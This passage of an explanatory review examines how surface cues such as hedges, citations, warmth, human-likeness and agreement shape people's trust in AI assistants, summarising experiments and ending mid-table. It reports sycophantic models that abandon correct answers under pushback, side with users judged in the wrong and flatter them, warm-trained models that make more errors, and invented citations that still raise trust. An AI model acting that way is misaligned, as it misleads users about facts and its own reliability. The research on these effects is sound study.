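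The benefit depends on the assistant being wrong a lot. In the first-person group, a hedge cost 3.0 percentage points when the assistant was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an assistant with accuracy a, the change in their own accuracy would be

8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a

At 50% accuracy, this is a gain of 2.7 points. At 90%, it is a loss of about 2 points, and it breaks even at about 74%. Adding hedges at random to an accurate assistant's answers would therefore probably do more harm than good, because it would discourage people from accepting right answers. Hedges that were more common on wrong answers could still help.

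### Citations, real and invented

A citation makes an answer look well researched, even to readers who don't open the link. They have to open it to see whether the page supports the answer, contradicts it or doesn't exist.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same text more, and were more willing to share it, when it came with references. The study detected no difference between accurate references and invented, broken or invalid ones. When the nine issues were considered separately, the effect of adding references was clear for only three. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results.

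Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust by about 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, and four more added almost nothing.

Some participants saw random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that even these increased trust. In a regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the effect was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, leaving a gain of about 0.12. The only direct comparison with uncited answers was limited to random citations that people had checked, and it found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

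The 0.27 is also puzzling. Citations appeared as numbers, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number, which they did for about 10% of cited answers. In the other cited answers, random and relevant citations looked the same, so irrelevance can't explain much of the drop. Chance differences between the groups might explain more of it. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes such differences look more significant than they are. Li and Aral's larger experiment is better evidence that people respond to links whose quality they haven't checked.

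In the Theta experiment, by contrast, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanations, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Right and wrong answers had links equally often, so the presence of links didn't indicate whether an answer was right, but the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any and about 20% when there were no sources.

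People opened a source in only a quarter of these cases, but that quarter accounts for slightly more than half of the overall improvement on wrong answers. This may be partly because careful people are more likely to click. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. Since 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, invented links would have reassured most participants without helping them correct wrong answers.

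Łajewska and Balog tested how people's choices change when an interface describes the evidence behind an answer. After participants chose between the two answers in each pair, they saw the same pair again with an added note. The note listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to its source, or said whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic. For the worse answers, the note said that they had no traceable source or might have missed important points. Participants chose the better answer in 165 of 300 comparisons with the note, up from 84 without it.

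These notes were always true, but participants still failed to choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some commented that sources don't matter for subjective questions. The study had no group that judged the pairs twice without notes, and participants may have guessed that the notes were meant to change their minds. Six of the 21 participants supplied 60% of the data. An assistant that wrongly described its claims as well supported might be just as persuasive, but this experiment didn't test that.

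### Whether surface cues replace performance

These results weaken the performance claim. In most of the experiments, people became more trusting or more reliant because of something unrelated to whether the answer was right. A developer could apparently increase trust by making an assistant's explanations longer, without making the assistant more accurate.

The perception claim may still hold, because the cues may work by making the assistant seem more capable. Steyvers and colleagues measured how likely people thought an answer was to be right, which is close to perceived ability for a single answer, and both length and wording changed it. If so, the weak relationship would be the one between actual performance and perceived ability, as the older studies also suggested. Li and Aral's results fit this account but can't be used to test it, because their trust score already includes how accurate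 people think the text is.

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the assistant's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and their willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91. But their beliefs about its ability, good intentions and integrity barely changed on average (3.90 and 3.86). People may have taken a hedge as information about one answer, not about the assistant. Or hedging may have made the assistant seem less able but more honest, leaving the average nearly the same. If perceived ability didn't change, something else must have made people less willing to use the assistant.

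Researchers could test this directly by telling participants how accurate an assistant is on the type of question they are about to see, checking that they believe it, and then varying the length or wording of the assistant's answers. If longer answers still increased trust, length would be affecting trust at least partly through something other than perceived ability.

Whether surface cues matter more than accuracy depends on the task. In the Theta experiment, explanations increased agreement by about 8 points on average, while people agreed slightly less often with right answers than with wrong ones. The surface cue therefore mattered more than correctness, but the questions were ones where people's intuitions mislead them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, and showing the reasoning raised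 overall acceptance by only 7 points. Both experiments compared right and wrong answers within one session, not a more accurate assistant with a less accurate one.

Surface cues can be informative, since the wording of an answer can reflect the model's confidence and a link can lead to a page that supports the answer. But Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write overly convincing explanations partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. If raters can't check the answers either, training will reward detail and assurance in wrong answers as well as right ones, which will make these cues less informative.

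## Warmth, empathy and human-likeness

Tone is another surface cue. An assistant might open its answer about the painkiller by saying it's sorry the patient is in pain, and close by asking how they have been sleeping. The patient may find the answer friendlier, but its tone doesn't show whether the list of interactions is complete.

Much of the research on tone uses the stereotype content model from social psychology, which Susan Fiske and colleagues developed to explain how people see social groups. According to the model, people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they set out to do). Perceived warmth and competence are close to what Yu calls perceived benevolence and perceived ability. In Yu's results for older AI, ability was much more closely related to trust than benevolence was.

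### How designers make an assistant seem warm or human

Some methods of making a language model sound warmer are simple changes of wording. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) lists expressions of empathy, informal language, inclusive pronouns such as "we", and phrases that validate the user's feelings.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, made one version of a chatbot seem more like a person by giving it a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji as its picture, colloquial language, replies of uneven length, and delays that mimicked typing. They separately varied the chatbot's sociability by telling the model to be warm and empathetic, ask friendly follow-up questions and match the user's style.

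Miederer (2026) concludes in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* that people may see automated agents as warm and competent even when they don't see them as human-like. In the first of two experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes and then wrote about what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well GPT-4o understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. An assistant that follows a conversation well may therefore seem human even if its tone is neutral, though people may also react to a friendly tone without noticing it.

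### Competence, warmth and two kinds of empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the competence, warmth and empathy of Gemini 2.0 in more than 2,000 exchanges with 115 participants. The participants, whose average age was 21, came from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area. Each discussed either biology, nineteenth-century US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

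For 58 participants, the researchers prompted the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and, independently, warmth at one of the same three levels. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding another person's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). If a user writes that they keep arguing with their sister, a chatbot showing cognitive empathy might identify what each of them wants, while one showing affective empathy might say it feels sad for the user.

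Each participant had two exchanges with the chatbot at each of the nine combinations of levels. After each pair of exchanges, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on several questions, including how much they trusted it. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when each trait was raised from minimal to maximal.

| Trait raised | Perceived competence | Perceived warmth | Human-likeness | Trust |
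|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.97 | +0.86 | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.40 | +2.83 | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.80 | +0.32 | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | −0.25 (could be chance) | +1.31 | +0.49 | No clear effect |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. Most of each effect came from the increase from minimal to medium levels. For competence, that increase raised trust by 1.97 points, while going from medium to maximal added only 0.34. For warmth, the same two increases added 0.54 points and almost nothing. Few popular assistants resemble the minimal versions, so both effects may be small over the range that users normally encounter.

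Kadambi and colleagues report the competence effect as d = 0.72, but it isn't comparable with the values of d in most other studies. A difference of 2.31 points is 0.72 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is 3.2, and on a scale from 1 to 7 it can't be much more than 3. The reported figure matches a different calculation, which divides the t statistic by the square root of its degrees of freedom:

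16.12 / √497 ≈ 0.72

In ordinary standard deviations, the effect is probably larger than 1. The same calculation gives 0.19 for warmth.

In this experiment, competence meant a competent manner rather than correct answers. The prompt described it as perceived ability and linked it to intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence. The researchers didn't grade the chatbot's answers. The minimal version may have been vague, hesitant or wrong, and participants evidently noticed a problem, since they rated it about three points less useful and two points more frustrating than the maximal version. The maximal version may have been more accurate, or it may only have sounded more capable. The experiment therefore supports the perception claim but doesn't test the performance claim.

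The warmth prompt listed trustworthiness among the traits of a warm chatbot, so some of the 0.60 may come from prompting the model to seem trustworthy and not just friendly.

### How much warmth adds to perceived ability

Warmth made the chatbot seem slightly more competent as well as friendlier, so part of its effect on trust may have come through perceived competence. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose that trust depends only on how competent and how warm the chatbot seems, with weights a and b. The first two rows of the table then give

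2.97a + 0.86b = 2.31

0.40a + 2.83b = 0.60

By this calculation, trust rises by about 0.75 points when the chatbot seems one point more competent, but by only about 0.11 points when it seems one point warmer. Half of warmth's effect on trust (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30) would come from making the chatbot seem more competent.

These weights come from the people who saw competence and warmth vary, but they also fit the results of those who saw empathy vary. They predict that cognitive empathy raises trust by about 0.63 points, and the actual increase was 0.50. They also predict that affective empathy barely changes trust, which is what Kadambi and colleagues found.

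Cognitive empathy may have helped mainly by making the answers seem better. The cognitive-empathy prompt raised perceived competence by 0.80 points but raised ratings of the chatbot's perspective-taking by only 0.31, less than the affective-empathy prompt did (0.46). A reply that addresses what the user is really asking is more useful, whether or not the user thinks of it as empathy.

The calculation is crude because it leaves out everything else that could affect trust, such as perceived honesty, and relies on a single question for each quality. Any overlap between the questions on competence and trust would make *a* too large.

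### Human-like cues in other chatbot experiments

Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled experiments that made text chatbots more or less human-like, covering 800 effect sizes from 142 papers and 41,642 participants. Human-like cues improved users' responses by g = 0.36 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). If responses follow a bell curve, the average user of a more human-like chatbot responded more favourably than about 64% of users of a less human-like one.

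This average combines trust with attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport and behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of the effect on trust. Klein also found that the benefit varied with the conditions. People may enjoy talking to a chatbot more, or feel closer to it, without trusting it more.

Lalot and Bertram observed this in *When the bot walks the talk* (2024), which reports two pilot studies with 313 people and a main study with 1,001. According to Kern's *Conversing with chatbots* (2025), a University of Basel article about the research, participants saw sample conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea and imagined using it. In the personalised version, the chatbot addressed users by name and referred to earlier conversations.

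People who thought Conversea had more ability and integrity trusted it more, while perceived benevolence mattered less. In Yu's results for older AI, by contrast, integrity was only weakly related to trust. It may be easier to judge the honesty of something that writes in sentences than that of a program that sorts CVs.

Personalisation made Conversea seem more able, more benevolent and more human, and people were keener to use it, but they didn't trust it significantly more. This is a problem for a strong version of the perception claim, because if greater perceived ability causes greater trust, personalisation should have increased trust too. Perhaps the gain in perceived ability was too small to have a detectable effect on trust. Kern reports that personalisation did not significantly raise perceived integrity, which may also have limited trust. Participants also imagined a conversation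 rather than having one, which gave them less to react to.

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries hold real conversations with GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version with both human-like design and sociable conversation 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither. The changes had no significant effect on how competent or intelligent people thought it was. They also did not raise trust across all countries, whether the researchers measured it with survey questions or with a game in which participants' choices affected real payments.

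The same design could raise trust in one country and lower it in another. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country comparisons for human-likeness exploratory. But the overall result agrees with the calculation from Kadambi and colleagues' data, since a design that leaves perceived competence unchanged should have little effect on trust.

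### Training a model to be warmer

These experiments show how people react to a warmer tone, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested how training models to be warmer changes their answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, making each reply warmer while keeping its meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

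The researchers then asked the original models and the warm ones the same questions. The warm models made more errors on all four sets, with increases of 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. With nothing added to the questions, the average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for the model and the type of question, which is smaller than the 10 to 30 points mentioned in the paper's abstract.

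The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a mistaken belief that the user had stated.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. If the extra training had damaged the models, they should have done worse on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but only the smallest model did, and on only one of the two tests. Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, but the error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on blunt, neutral rewrites of the same conversations, and these models' error rates changed by between a rise of 3 points and a fall of 13. Something about warmth,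 and not just retraining, therefore seems to have caused the increase in errors.

One possible reason is that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. Someone comforting a friend may soften bad news or avoid disagreeing, and a model that learns to sound like that person may learn to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

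The five models date from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods to give their assistants a personality. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. The results show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but not by how much in any particular product.

### When warmth points the wrong way

Whether warmth misleads a patient depends on what they are comparing. Suppose a company has a model that gets 12% of drug questions wrong, and trains a warm version that gets 19% wrong. Warmth would mislead a patient who chose the warm version because it seemed to care, since they would see over 50% more errors.

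If the patient compares assistants from two companies, the friendlier one may well be more accurate because it runs on a better model. If one assistant is equally warm in every reply, its tone can't help the patient tell which answers are wrong. Its warmth then has a likelihood ratio of 1, by the same measure used for hedges.

A warm tone can also lead people to accept errors that the model would have made anyway. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on how people check answers to six factual questions, participants used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and both chatbots gave the same right and wrong answers. When the answers were wrong, people agreed more with the warm chatbot. With Ibrahim and colleagues' results, this suggests that warmth could both add errors and make users more likely to accept them. However, no single experiment has shown both effects in the same assistant, and prompting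 a model to add friendly phrases changes it much less than retraining does.

### Facts, advice and emotional support

Some researchers do find that warmth matters more than competence. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, cite a survey from China in which perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a literature review, describes a study in which warmth produced more trust than competence did when the chatbots were human-like, while competence produced more when they were machine-like. Language models may belong in the human-like group, since about 68% of participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat human-like.

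However, the review found that experiments on human-like features had mixed results, and several detected no effect on trust or an effect only under some conditions. The Chinese survey also can't show whether warmth or trust came first. The balance between warmth and competence probably depends on what people want from the assistant.

For factual questions, there is little evidence that warmth increases trust much beyond making an assistant seem capable. But a small effect on trust doesn't guarantee a small effect on reliance, as the extra agreement with wrong answers shows.

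The evidence on advice is more mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 UK adults read about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The warm version added greetings, emojis and praise for the user's questions. Participants noticed the warmth but didn't trust the assistant detectably more. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% changed their minds, and warmth had no detectable effect on that share.

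Warmth even made the assistant less persuasive when it did not tailor its explanations to the user's background. In that case, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the warm version than with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. They also note that people rated even the neutral version 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the middle of the scale. If ordinary assistants are already friendly, making them friendlier may add little.

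The flood decision was imaginary and had no right answer, so participants had nothing to lose. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, varied the risk of following advice on cybersecurity and public health. Supportive language increased affective trust (trust based on feeling), but affective trust predicted adherence only when the risk was low. Trust based on competence and reliability was the strongest predictor at both levels of risk. A patient might therefore follow a friendly assistant's tip about sleep but want signs that it is competent and reliable before following its advice to combine two drugs.

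Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. These users may have cared a lot about competence but mistaken a confident, outgoing manner for it. Similarly, *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes research on medical chatbots in which empathic replies seemed warmer, and this warmth increased users' trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it.

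The case for warmth is strongest in emotional support, where it is part of what the user came for. If someone wants comfort after an argument, a cold reply fails even if everything in it is correct. The user can also tell immediately whether they feel comforted, much as the plant operator can check the gauge.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared transcripts of their conversations and were interviewed. All 24 valued the convenience, including the speed of getting help. Their trust grew from familiarity as the AI adapted to them, from understanding how it works, and from knowing that they controlled the conversation. The researchers found that the AI's consistently personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage some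 of this trust, but also to make people more likely to forget that they were talking to a machine.

Even among these users, trust didn't depend on warmth alone. The study can't show how much warmth mattered relative to other factors, because it had no comparison group and recruited people who had already chosen to confide in AI. The importance of warmth may also vary with people's needs. Volpato and colleagues cite research on social anxiety in which people with more severe problems came to trust AI because it seemed empathetic and didn't judge them. Among people with milder symptoms, the AI's poor accuracy, limited memory and shallow grasp of their situation reduced trust.

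Users can't tell whether guidance was good from how comforted they feel. Someone who asks for help after an argument may feel calmer within a minute but still not know whether to take the advice to cut off contact with their sister. The same is true of a patient who feels low and asks whether to stop an antidepressant. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, of all the emotional contexts, accuracy fell most when users said they were sad, which is also when a warm reply is likely to be most welcome.

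## Agreement and flattery

People often put their own opinion into a question. For example, a patient may tell the assistant that their new painkiller is surely safe with their antidepressant and ask it to confirm this. If it does, the answer looks correct to the patient because it matches what they already believe, even though they still haven't checked anything.

Agreement can therefore act as a performance cue, meaning evidence about how often the assistant is right. The cue is misleading if the assistant would have agreed with whatever the patient wrote. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement.

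### How agreement can pass for accuracy

Agreement is real evidence when the assistant reaches its answer independently. Suppose a user is 90% sure of their answer to a yes-or-no question and expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time. If the two agree, either both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The user should then think that the assistant is right with probability

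0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 97%

If they disagree, the same reasoning gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A sensible user will therefore count most agreements as successes and most disagreements as failures.

This goes wrong when the user is overconfident or the assistant isn't independent. Suppose the user is wrong on 45% of the answers they feel 90% sure of, as people were in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. An assistant that always agrees is then right only 55% of the time but looks 97% accurate. An independent assistant that is right 80% of the time agrees with this user on 53% of questions, and looks

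0.53 × 0.97 + 0.47 × 0.31 ≈ 66%

accurate. The user would trust the worse assistant more. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that agreement could do more than blur the difference between two assistants, as unnoticed errors do. It could reverse their order.

The effect depends on how sure the user is. Someone who is only guessing would put the assistant's chance of being right at 80% whether or not it agreed with them, because a guess gives them no evidence about whether the assistant is right.

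### Agreement, flattery and validation

Agreement is endorsement of the user's claim, as when the assistant confirms that the two drugs are safe together. Flattery is praise for the user, such as telling the patient that their question is thoughtful. Validation treats the user's feelings or actions as reasonable, for instance by assuring a patient who has already taken both drugs that anyone in pain would have done the same.

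An assistant can validate someone by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who thinks they did something wrong. If the assistant says they did nothing wrong, it contradicts them but tells them what they want to hear.

The three also vary separately in practice. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly ("soft") and one strongly ("hard").

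| Version | Validated the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 50% | 20% | 53% | 82% |
| Default | 78% | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Soft sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 54% | 45% |
| Hard sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 54% | 9% |

The last two columns come from different sets of questions. All four versions answered about equally well when nobody offered an opinion, but they differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. The two sycophantic versions were equally validating, but the hard one abandoned far more correct answers, so a user couldn't tell from its supportive manner how easily it would change its answer.

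The default version was already fairly sycophantic, and it isn't unusual. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had decided that the writer had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people react, published in *Science* in 2026. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI reply that told them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic version.

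| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Performance trust covers whether the model is capable and dependable, and moral trust covers whether it is truthful and has integrity. In the second experiment, performance trust rose by 0.43 points and moral trust by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 7. These gains are modest, but the sycophantic version had given users no reason to think it more capable, except that it took their side.

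Participants don't seem to have recognised the agreement as bias. Some described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest, and such remarks were about as common among people who had talked to the other version. We'd expect this if agreement works as a performance cue, because someone who believes they behaved well will think that an impartial judge would say so.

However, in the second experiment, the researchers instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to that version condemning people, rather than to the first version agreeing with them. Neither experiment included a version that took no side, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

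### Agreement with and without praise

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, used a gentler comparison. They had 224 US adults discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which either adopted the user's view or kept giving both sides. In both conditions, it either praised the user or kept a neutral tone.

When the chatbot's tone was neutral, participants found it more authentic if it agreed with them than if it stayed balanced (4.09 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale). When the chatbot praised them, they found it less authentic if it agreed (3.55 against 4.03). People who found it more authentic also trusted it more. Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust when the chatbot doesn't flatter the user and lowers trust when it does.

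One participant who had talked to the neutral, agreeing version of the chatbot noticed the agreement but attributed it to the good points he had been making. Another, whose chatbot had added praise to its agreement, compared it to a yes-man. Users can evidently take agreement either as a sign that their argument is good or as an attempt to please them.

The evidence on trust is indirect, though, because Sun and Wang estimated how much agreement changed the chatbot's perceived authenticity and how closely that authenticity was associated with trust. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire. Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which was a second route to trust. Praise had a separate benefit, making the chatbot seem more like a social being. But participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising version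 4.97 for how complimentary and friendly it was and the neutral version 4.81.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment offers some support. They also varied whether the reply sounded like a machine or a close friend. If their regression used the standard coding, agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points in the machine-like style but had almost no effect in the friendly style (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02).

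In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied what people perceive as sycophantic. In the two studies that established and tested their final scale, 586 people each read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation.

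| Perceived quality | Correlation with trust, first study | Correlation with trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Agreement looks irrelevant to trust here, but chatbots that seemed to agree more also seemed more obsequious (r = 0.61 and 0.49), which could hide a benefit. A partial correlation estimates the link between agreement (A) and trust (T) among chatbots that seem equally obsequious (O):

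r(AT, holding O constant) = (r_AT − r_AO × r_OT) / √((1 − r_AO²)(1 − r_OT²))

This gives (−0.01 + 0.61 × 0.26) / 0.77 ≈ 0.19 for the first study and about 0.23 for the second. Holding excitement constant as well lowers them to 0.18 and 0.14. These are weak correlations between opinions, but they fit Sun and Wang's conclusion that agreement helps when the flattery is removed.

The raters were also judging chatbots that were talking to someone else. A chatbot that agreed with its user didn't necessarily agree with the rater, so agreement should have been a weaker performance cue for raters than for users. The negative result for flattery may not apply to users either, since compliments are easier to recognize as insincere when they are meant for someone else.

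### Agreement beyond the default

Someone choosing between real assistants needs to know how a sycophantic assistant compares with an ordinary one, rather than with one that condemns the user. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of an assistant. Trust in the accuracy-first version averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the default. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.52 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Trust in either sycophantic version did not differ detectably from trust in the default.

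So a version that held on to more correct answers under pressure earned less trust. This fits poorly with the performance claim but doesn't refute it, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other questions. The policy questions have no agreed answer, so participants could not see the accuracy-first version being right when they were wrong. They also found that version less respectful. The instructions changed both its tone and its readiness to agree, and either change could have lowered trust.

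It is easier to explain why the experiment found no gain in trust from extra sycophancy. The default version already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on three standard tests (50% would be neutral), and users already trusted it a good deal, so there was little room for more agreement to help. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

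*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a much larger sample of 1,510 US adults. Each made ten decisions from a pool of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot before deciding. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

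People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though chance could explain that difference. Usefulness and trust are different, but questionnaire ratings of the two usually correlate. The effects are tiny, and they are mainly evidence against the idea that each further increase in agreement makes an assistant more appealing. Participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by a larger margin, 0.18 points.

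Companies may already have brought their assistants close to the level of agreement users like best. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, report that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

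Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, even though the chatbot favoured each side's own view. Among people who decided alone, those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected choices to move further apart. The more sycophantic version removed most of the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no AI.

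Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect an assistant to favour their side and correct for this. Someone who knows that the assistant always gives more reasons for their view than against it can ignore the extra reasons and still learn from the objections. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. If this is right, agreement is a false performance cue mainly for people who underestimate how readily the assistant agrees.

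### Noticing the agreement and checking the answer

Users can take a chatbot's tendency to agree into account only if they notice it. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students to find the errors in two machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the students' misconceptions, and the other corrected them. The researchers tried to keep the chatbots otherwise similar.

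The students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their programs with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. Despite this large difference, they didn't rate the two significantly differently for reliability or helpfulness, and 71% described no difference related to sycophancy. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

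The students could see their programs' scores, and they reported less improvement after working with the sycophantic chatbot, but some blamed themselves. One thought they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot hadn't offered alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended. Users find it harder to blame a sycophantic assistant for a visible failure because the idea that failed was their own.

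Users did notice the sycophancy in an experiment by Carro (2024), *Flattering to Deceive*. In it, 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version that always agreed with their first answer. They had to consult it on the first question and could choose whether to use it on the other two. With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version.

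Carro showed half of each group the correct answers. Among users of the sycophantic version, trust ratings fell significantly only for those who saw the answers. This would be expected if feedback helps users see that agreement is a misleading sign of trustworthiness. But with about 25 people in each subgroup, a significant fall in one but not the other doesn't establish that the two differed.

Some people became suspicious without feedback. Sixteen of those who never saw the correct answers followed the sycophantic version throughout, but 15 of them said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate. Most blamed its tendency to agree with them. Carro describes the agreement as highly exaggerated, and people who were guessing at a month had little reason to feel confirmed when the chatbot repeated their guess. Carro also excluded participants whose sycophantic chatbot had lapsed into giving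 accurate answers, which made the contrast sharper than it would be in normal use.

Outside experiments, some users test for sycophancy themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community for ChatGPT users. One user deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of other assistants, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question. Users who noticed sycophancy often wrote that they had lost confidence in ChatGPT. But Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample would mostly exclude people who had never noticed it.

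The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What the agreeable version was compared with | Could users learn the right answer? | Result of more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A version that took the other side | No | More trust |
| Sun and Wang | A balanced version | No | More trust without praise, less with it (indirect evidence) |
| Naveed and Fain | The default | No | No detectable change in trust |
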